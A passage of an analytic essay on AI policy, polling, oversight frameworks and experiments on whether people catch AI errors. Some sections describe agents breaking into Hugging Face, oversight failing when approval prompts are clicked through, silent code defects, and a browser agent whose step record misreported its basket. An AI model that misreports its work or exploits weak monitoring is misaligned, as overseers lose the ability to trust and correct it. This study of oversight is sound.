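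Some pollsters have asked voters to weigh caution on AI against competition with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a similar preference among 1,741 registered voters.

Survey answers can depend even more on the alternative offered than on the cost. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between several pairs of options, and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

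| Poll | First option | Second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Vigers and Lall | Safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Speed, even with fewer safety rules | 80% to 9% |
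| Fox News | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |

Only 21% of voters chose a ban when they could have mandatory standards instead, so the third row does not show that 63% want a ban. Many of the 63% were probably rejecting the absence of rules. The wording also favored the standards, describing them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option of no regulation placed all responsibility on users.

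Polls about a pause need similar care. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of adults would like an immediate pause on some advanced AI, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September 2026 wanted to stop AI altogether. Most respondents wanted slower development, and most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both could happen only if China slowed down too, yet in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 49% of voters wanted the United States to act on its own and 51% favoured coordinating with other countries.

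The public is also divided over who should be in charge. In the December Fox poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and reports in *Americans and AI 2026* that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Since 2024, distrust of the government to regulate AI has risen from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Some of this distrust is therefore probably distrust of whichever party holds power, which a better-designed regulator would do little to change.

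### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. The signatories want the option to slow down because they think competition prevents any company or country from doing so alone.

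The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz reproduces both statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI believes that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and Anthropic wants tools that give society time to prepare. Neither company promises a slowdown in its statement. Sam Altman similarly said in a podcast that pacing development may become necessary so that society can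 adapt to new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The letter therefore shows that some of the best-informed people in the industry are worried, but not that most employees are. Nobody knows how many of the others disagreed, feared for their jobs or never read it.

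The letter's cautious wording also helped it attract signatures, because people could sign whether they expected to need a slowdown within months or hoped never to need one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter understates the danger. He also asked how stronger oversight, one of the letter's aims, would solve the problem of machines that improve themselves. Other critics saw even preparing for an international agreement as a step towards tyranny.

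### Dissent in industry and government

Advocates of open models often accept some oversight but object to limits on who may have a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests in its full title that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, but the paper accepts that access limits and licensing can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. It proposes controls on computing hardware, based on open technical standards so that no single company or country can dominate the controls. The rules would expire unless lawmakers renewed them.

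Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open weights and published its own position instead. According to Willison, the company warned of misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had never advocated a ban. The two sides' stated positions are thus closer than their rivalry suggests, and they mainly disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has questioned the need for an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His view allows for careful oversight inside each company but leaves the decision to pause with the developer. Meta's chief scientist, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", evidently wants governments to prepare in case leaving that decision to developers isn't enough.

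President Donald Trump, the most powerful dissenter, opposes slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that his administration described the previous government's AI requirements as barriers to innovation and told agencies to review them. In September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

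His administration has still intervened in individual releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. The administration seems to object more to fixed rules that would also bind the government than to government power over AI. Companies have trouble planning for such interventions, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competing companies alike.

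The elections of November 2026 strengthened supporters of regulation, but not enough to override a presidential veto. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours slowing the AI race, puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for it, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might win that much support, and respondents to Uuk and colleagues' survey rated both measures highly. He doubts that Congress has the votes for the slowdown he considers necessary.

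## Why the frameworks converge, and the arguments against them

Kandikatla and Radeljić see general agreement on the importance of human oversight, and the EU, NIST, the AI companies and many academic researchers call for it, though they disagree about much else. They may have recognised the same risks independently, borrowed from one another, or chosen a demand that requires little of them and moves responsibility to someone else. The explanation affects how strong the agreement is as evidence. It is a good reason to take the conclusion seriously if the groups reached it separately, but it is closer to a single opinion if most of them copied it from one source.

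### One clause, from 2019 to 2024

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. Under its original wording, reproduced in a review by the OECD (2024), those who build or run AI systems should put in place "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination" to protect human rights and democratic values.

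The G20 group of large economies had its own AI principles less than three weeks later. The background to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that the G20 principles came from the OECD's text, and the first principle in G20 (2019) repeats the OECD's word for word. The copying is unsurprising, since more than half of the G20's member countries also belong to the OECD.

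Later links are less certain. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, lists "Human oversight and determination" among its principles. "Determination" is an unusual word to use here, so the drafters probably knew the OECD's text.

In May 2024 the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the phrase the EU's expert group had used in 2019 for the first of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The OECD may therefore have borrowed wording from other frameworks as well as influencing them. New risks may explain why governments revised the clause, since the OECD's review warned that people might use AI systems for purposes their designers never intended, or misuse them deliberately or by accident.

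The same revision added that it should be possible to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. This resembles the override and stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved two months earlier. The OECD's summary of the change refers to human interaction, but the clause does not, so an automatic shutdown could satisfy it.

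No clear evidence links the OECD's oversight clause to the AI Act. According to the OECD's review, the EU adopted the OECD's definition of an "AI system" and NIST used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, but neither concerns oversight.

A better-documented model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 20 restrict such decisions or attach conditions to them. For example, legislators in Argentina, Kenya and Mauritius proposed or passed default bans much like the GDPR's.

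### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Similar wording alone does not prove borrowing. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of public lists of government AI systems, points out that governments with similar administrative problems and a limited vocabulary for AI may write similar documents without borrowing from each other. To establish borrowing, a researcher needs evidence of a relationship, such as a shared template, technical assistance or officials' accounts of their decisions.

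Researchers can at least measure how much text two documents share. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the exact five-, eight- and ten-word phrases that pairs of school guidance documents share, and shows an example of copying between West Virginia, Utah and a template from the organisation TeachAI. Two documents are unlikely to share a ten-word phrase by coincidence, but they could both use a phrase as short as "human oversight" without copying. The counts don't show who copied whom, so researchers also need dates and drafting records.

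If authors had recognised the risks independently, they would probably describe similar duties in different words and tie each duty to a hazard in their own field. Tang and colleagues' proposal that experts approve requests for the most sensitive laboratory tools seems to fit this pattern, because its reasons concern laboratory hazards and would make little sense for a bank. But full independence is rare in such a small field. For example, Jonas Schuett, who led the 2023 survey of experts, also co-wrote one of the best-known academic cases for regulating frontier AI.

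If authors call for human oversight because doing so demands little of them, we would expect them to tend to do it without providing money, time or a test of performance, and to insist on it most when they face criticism. Green's survey fits this fairly well. The ten documents it includes about controversial American tools that predict crime or child neglect all stress that staff can depart from the tool's score. Many came from the vendors and agencies that the public would otherwise have blamed. National strategies offer weaker support. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) finds that they increasingly share ethical principles but differ on inclusion and public participation, which would require governments to share some power.

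The low cost of human oversight explains the AI Act less well, because Article 14 requires providers to change their products and the Act imposes significant penalties for violations. Low cost also does little to explain the frontier safety frameworks, which give responsibility to a company's own leaders.

A legislature could test this explanation by making organisations fully liable for their AI systems' errors, even when an employee had approved the output. Since approval would no longer protect them from liability, organisations that kept their reviewers would presumably believe that the reviewers catch errors.

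For now, borrowing explains much of the shared wording, and low cost probably explains part of its appeal to organisations that deploy AI. Neither shows that the frameworks are wrong about the risks. People can copy a good idea or adopt one for a bad reason, so the arguments need assessing separately.

### The case for human oversight

The argument that most frameworks rely on can be set out like this:

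1. However carefully a developer tests an AI system, some of its errors will appear only in use.
2. A person who knows the situation can catch some of these errors in time to prevent or reverse harm.
3. Someone must answer for decisions that harm people, and a machine cannot.
4. People should be able to contest a decision before someone with the power to change it.
5. An institution has a better claim to be obeyed when people there exercise judgement in individual cases.
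6. Organisations should therefore assign people to monitor consequential AI systems and give them the power to intervene.

Few would dispute that testing misses errors. Whether people catch them is an empirical question, and the argument for human oversight also assumes, without stating it, that overseers remove more harm than they add. Green cites studies in which American judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, raising detention rates. The judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

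The premises about accountability, contestation and legitimacy depend less on how many errors a human reviewer finds. Someone who loses a welfare benefit has reason to want a hearing even if officials uphold nine decisions in ten. The OECD therefore asks that people harmed by an AI system's output receive enough information to challenge it. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey grant a right to human intervention. Green objects that such a right helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and often only after the harm is done.

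The argument supports giving people power over consequential systems, but it supports any particular arrangement, including a human in the loop, much less strongly. None of its premises requires a person to approve every output. Contesting a decision requires a reviewer who is available afterwards, and accountability requires a manager with authority over the system. A clerk who can veto payments might catch errors as well as one who approves each payment.

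### The case for regulating developers

Regulation rests on a separate argument, which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made for the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023):

1. Frontier AI could severely harm people who neither build nor use it.
2. Developers know more about their models' dangers than governments or customers do.
3. Competition penalises a developer that spends more on safety than its rivals.
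4. Lawsuits after a catastrophe cannot solve this, because no company could compensate all the victims.
5. Public authorities should therefore set safety standards, obtain the information they need and enforce the standards.

Anderljung and colleagues add three difficulties specific to frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and capabilities spread as others reproduce or steal them. Their proposals include standards, registration and reporting, and a supervisory authority with enforcement powers, and they also discuss licences.

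Much of this was a forecast in 2023. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face, a company that neither built them nor was using them, which makes harm to third parties more plausible. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause offer some support for the claim about competition.

Officials who know less than developers may write poor rules. The claim about information therefore supports reporting duties and outside evaluation more directly than it supports detailed technical requirements.

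A regulator who accepted this argument could require automatic spending limits or outside testing without requiring an individual overseer. A hospital that wants a radiologist to check its software need not want a new law.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions under which a person can oversee an AI system effectively. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

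On this account, a human overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions to a sufficient degree: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together also make her morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

These conditions are useful for examining approval prompts, which let a user decide whether an AI agent may take a particular action. Suppose an accountant has an agent tidy her firm's invoice records, and she gets a prompt to click yes or no to running a clean-up script.

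She has causal power only if clicking "no" prevents the deletion. If the agent can still delete the files with a command it already has permission to use, her refusal is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. If the firm has no backup, her power is also very limited once she clicks "yes", because she cannot undo a mistake.

Epistemic access is often harder to provide. The prompt may show a script's name but not the 3,000 files the script would delete, or it may show code that an accountant cannot read. A plain list of those files would help her more than a stronger warning.

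An overseer's self-control includes keeping her attention on the task. By the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, she may click "yes" before she has taken in the request. Sterz and colleagues give the similar example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

Her intentions are mixed, because she also wants to finish the invoices by five. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a hiring manager who has to both find the best candidates and correct the system's unfairness. The firm could make the conflict worse by requiring a written reason for refusals but not for approvals. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating.

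If each condition held for 90% of prompts, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66%. In practice the conditions are not independent, since a tired accountant loses attention and understanding together. Still, fixing only one, for example with a better stop button, may achieve little.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers much of this but has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also note that the article mentions a system's output but not its input. An accountant who doesn't know that the agent is working from last year's records could understand its output perfectly and still approve a mistake.

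The four conditions are better for diagnosing bad oversight than for certifying good oversight. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open what counts as "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge and powers from overseeing an admissions tool. They also accept that researchers still have to find out which measures help in practice.

### Objections to human oversight

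Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that engineers automate industrial plants because operators are unreliable, then ask the operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand also lose the skill, yet they must take over in the most unusual situations. Green extends the argument to algorithms. An agency adopts one because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

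Oversight can still be useful, because a system that is better on average may still be worse in some cases, and a person can help if she can tell which. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system proceeds alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set, and for certain tasks limiting her choice in this way makes the joint decisions more accurate. The method doesn't help when the set contains only a wrong answer, because no person reviews it.

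Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making flawed systems acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court was concerned about errors and bias, but it relied on that discretion and a written warning to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the defendant needs better protection than a judge who may not recognise a bad prediction.

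Under his alternative, an agency must first justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public must then review and approve the plan before the agency can use the algorithm.

Gaube and colleagues, whose work grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, agree with Green that human oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control. Their disagreement with him is partly about definitions. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result. Gaube and colleagues also include staff who look for patterns across many cases and compliance officers who enforce the law, which is closer to what Green calls institutional oversight.

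They still differ on what to do while evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use, whereas the Dagstuhl group focuses on designing better oversight and leaves open what to do when oversight is infeasible. Green's rule seems right for a tool that can help send someone to prison. But applying it everywhere could also block systems that would replace an even worse human process.

Johann Laux, a member of the Dagstuhl group, gave another reply in a 2024 article on institutionalised distrust. Democracies guard against incompetent or dishonest officials by making them give reasons, limiting their terms, having them decide in groups and letting courts review their decisions. Laux wants to apply similar principles to people who oversee AI. A bank, for example, could rotate its reviewers, ask them to justify approvals as well as refusals, and have a second team recheck a sample of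 their decisions.

In reply, he accepts Green's evidence that individuals are unreliable and tries to build an organisation that can cope with it. I find this more convincing than training alone, but the extra people help only if they make different mistakes, so a committee whose members all defer to the same score adds expense with little benefit.

Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong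 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation.

The conditions of Sterz and colleagues suggest a fairer way to assign blame. If an employer gives a reviewer four seconds per case, she lacks epistemic access, and more of the responsibility lies with whoever set her quota. People's own feelings seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. But employers and courts do not have to share this view, so the reviewer is protected from unfair blame only if her contract or the law holds the organisation responsible for the conditions it created.

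*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, argues that better AI can weaken oversight because people need practice to keep their skills. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may lose the ability to notice omissions. The article offers little direct evidence that overseers have already lost such skills, but the mechanism is plausible, and Bainbridge described much the same effect in plant operators.

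It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. This need not take much time. If drafting a contract takes eight hours and reviewing one takes an hour, a lawyer who drafts every tenth contract herself and reviews the rest spends an average of 1.7 hours on each. New lawyers are a bigger problem, because they would need far more practice to acquire the skill. Practice also cannot help much once a system does work that no unaided person can follow. Overseers would then need other ways to check the work, such as the formal proofs that mathematicians use.

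### Objections to regulation

Regulators may come to serve the companies they supervise. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. Large developers may also welcome strict licences that smaller rivals cannot obtain, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. That doesn't refute the paper's argument, but it is a good reason to ask who would benefit from a particular rule.

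Supporters can reply that without a regulator the developer decides alone, which is roughly what a fully captured regulator would allow. Capture could still be worse for the public than having no regulator if official approval created false confidence or kept out a safer competitor. Laux's principles would also help here, since officials can publish their reasons, serve fixed terms and answer to courts.

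Compliance costs burden small developers most. A $2 million audit is 0.2% of a $1 billion budget but 20% of a $10 million one. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by limiting the most expensive duties to the most capable models, as the EU does for models with systemic risk.

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can monitor its use and withdraw it, but open developers cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Size limits do not solve this problem. A strict duty to recall models would in effect ban the open release of any model it covered. Such a ban may be justified for a model that makes biological weapons much easier to build, but it would be excessive for preventing spam.

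Rules also go out of date quickly. The OECD's principles are broad, yet it revised its definition of an AI system in 2023 and several of the principles in 2024. Its next report on them is not due until 2029. Legislators can keep the law general and leave the details to technical standards, which are easier to update. But Sterz and colleagues warn that Article 14 says so little about what makes oversight effective that standards bodies may write rules that courts later reject. Vague laws last longer, but companies have more trouble knowing whether they comply with them.

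Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, which would give society time to adapt. Because experts disagree so much about the risks, they favour policies that would help under many forecasts. They call this approach resilience, which means reducing the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. Against phishing, for example, they would rely more on email filters than on restricting the model, which has no information about whether a persuasive message will be used for marketing or fraud. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few developers because a society that relies on those limits may be badly prepared when they fail.

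Supporters of regulation can accept much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which usually require legislation. The two sides disagree mainly about harms that arrive too fast, or are too severe, for society to recover from. Unlike money lost to fraud, which a bank can refund, a pathogen can't be recalled once it has begun to spread.

Restrictions can also give defenders time to prepare. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra give approved defenders a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. This form of resilience depends on limited access. Its benefit depends on how long rival and open models take to catch up, and on whether defenders finish their repairs by then.

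## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Advocates of human oversight assume that a person can catch some of an AI system's errors in time. Experiments testing this have mostly had discouraging results. People failed for different reasons in different experiments, so a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another.

### A discriminatory system and a fair one

In summer 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that these professionals followed a discriminatory AI system as often as a fair one.

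The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. Human resources staff earned more if the person they chose was good at sums, and bankers earned more if the person repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

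The professionals paid little attention to either model, so this result does not show blind obedience. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by always following either model.

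Still, this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model they no longer did, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. A biased system can do considerable harm even when its overseers mostly ignore it, because if its recommendations change only one choice in 20, they still change 500 of 10,000 decisions.

Despite the warning, people were no more sceptical of the generic model than of the fair one. But every participant with the generic model got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the model more without it. This matters for the AI Act because a warning is the cheapest way to meet Article 14's requirement for awareness of automation bias.

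The payment scheme also gave participants a reason to follow the discriminatory model, because it rewarded performance and not fairness. Many employers reward people in a similar way. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Under Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, these overseers had the power to intervene but mixed intentions. They also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both.

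### Résumés with biased recommendations

People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 online participants in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Four candidates had about equally good résumés; two were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

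Participants first chose candidates without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For well-paid jobs, they favoured the white candidates 49% of the time without AI, 90% when the system recommended only the white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only the others. Under moderate bias, their choices did not differ significantly from the system's. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some of these conditions.

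Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious. However, participants could hardly have recognised most of this bias, because each saw one round with moderate bias and one with severe bias, and a recommendation of two well-qualified white men looks reasonable by itself. The discrimination shows up only across many rounds, where the senior staff in Gaube and colleagues' systemic layer would look for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that biased advice gets past individual reviewers, but weaker evidence that they overlook clear mistakes.

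The researchers excluded 345 of 2,300 rounds because someone had chosen the unqualified candidate. This is standard practice, but it removes the least attentive 15% of decisions, and a real employer would face the consequences of those decisions. The researchers also dropped another 429 rounds because of an error in how often the system had recommended each group.

Several differences could explain why participants followed the AI much more closely in Washington than in the Commission's experiment. The European professionals had relevant work experience, could earn more by choosing well and saw how the model weighted each characteristic. The American participants got a flat $8.65, and most had little or no experience of hiring. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered.

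### Large errors that people left alone

A reviewer may also correct a system often but miss the errors that matter most. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

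Predictions were slightly worse with a human in the loop, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentile points on average instead of 17.4. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, but they changed those with the largest errors slightly less often than the others (60% compared with 64%). They also adjusted them less, by 9.6 points on average compared with 11.3 for estimates with smaller errors. The largest errors were at least 26 points, so an average adjustment in the right direction would still have left an error of more than 16.

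The likely reason is that participants had the same nine facts as the model. The profile didn't show when a student had done far better than those facts would suggest. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova stress that results will depend on the algorithm's reliability and on the reviewer's expertise and access to the information behind a recommendation. Their finding probably applies to a recruiter who sees only the CVs that the software has ranked, but it is much weaker evidence about a doctor who has also examined the patient.

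The loss of 0.6 points is small, but participants who could adjust the estimates were more confident in their predictions, even though these were less accurate. Participants also favored human oversight, although it made the results worse in this task. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 for never to 100 for always, they gave an average answer of 75.

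### One dangerous command

A coding agent's approval prompts are a different test because the reviewer can sometimes see that an action is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the result to justify its new default, in which an automated classifier reviews each action instead of the user.

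A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

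The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding human review to the classifier would have prevented hardly any more of these mistakes, because testers caught few commands and the classifier also caught nearly all of those.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Habit or fatigue may explain the decline, but even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five commands in six, so shorter shifts would not solve the problem. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, which would account for part of the drop.

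The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to programmers at work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The test also covered only one way of asking for permission, and a clearer prompt might have produced a better result. But Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, which suggests that quick approval is common outside the laboratory too.

Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate from this experiment for either the testers or the classifier. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if reviewers look more carefully when they know the stakes are high, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

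### A thousand actions, two of them dangerous

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and two of them are dangerous. On average, a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions would miss 1.73 of the two, while a classifier that catches 89% would miss 0.22. At 20 seconds per action, the person would need a little over five and a half hours to review all 1,000.

Even this estimate overstates how many dangerous actions the person would catch. She would pass the fiftieth prompt within the first 17 minutes, and at the 5% detection rate that Anthropic found after that point, she would miss on average 1.9 of the two dangerous actions.

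However, the better arrangement depends on both the detection rate and how many of the 998 safe actions the classifier blocks. A classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous action but be useless. The table is based on two possible false-alarm rates and an assumed two minutes for a person to check each blocked action.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked | Reviewing time |
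|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews everything | 1.73 | Unknown | 5 h 33 min |
| Classifier with 1% false alarms | 0.22 | 10 | 24 min |
| Classifier with 5% false alarms | 0.22 | 50 | 1 h 43 min |

The classifier still saves the reviewer time in both cases. It would stop saving her time only if it blocked more than about one in six safe actions. But when it blocks 5% of safe actions, only about one in 29 blocked actions is dangerous. A reviewer who checks 28 harmless actions for each dangerous one could easily start approving everything again.

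In the worst case, she would judge blocked actions no better than the testers judged ordinary prompts. If she had the final say on everything the classifier blocked, she would let most of the dangerous actions through, and the two together would stop only 12% of them. She would probably do better than that, because a block is itself a warning. But a low false-alarm rate clearly matters for safety as well as convenience, and Anthropic's comparison would be much more informative if it included the false-alarm rate.

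### Results that look right

Many errors by agents are less obvious than a dangerous command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers recorded the participants' clicks, gaze and heart rate, and asked how confident they were.

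Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed the silent defects, even though many felt very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, while others found evidence of it and misread it. Activity logs would have shown all of them inspecting and testing code, so activity is a poor measure of oversight.

Before the experiment, the same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and the interviews suggest why people stop checking. Participants said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the system had been right several times. That is a sensible way to save effort as long as the user can tell which tasks are risky. Some participants realised they had stopped paying attention only after an obvious error, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist.

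The end of a task may therefore be the wrong time to check for errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work. But this kind of supervision also has problems.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays a written record of its steps. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company found the record long and tiring to read. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, the person and the agent got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The record listed three items as added to the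 basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

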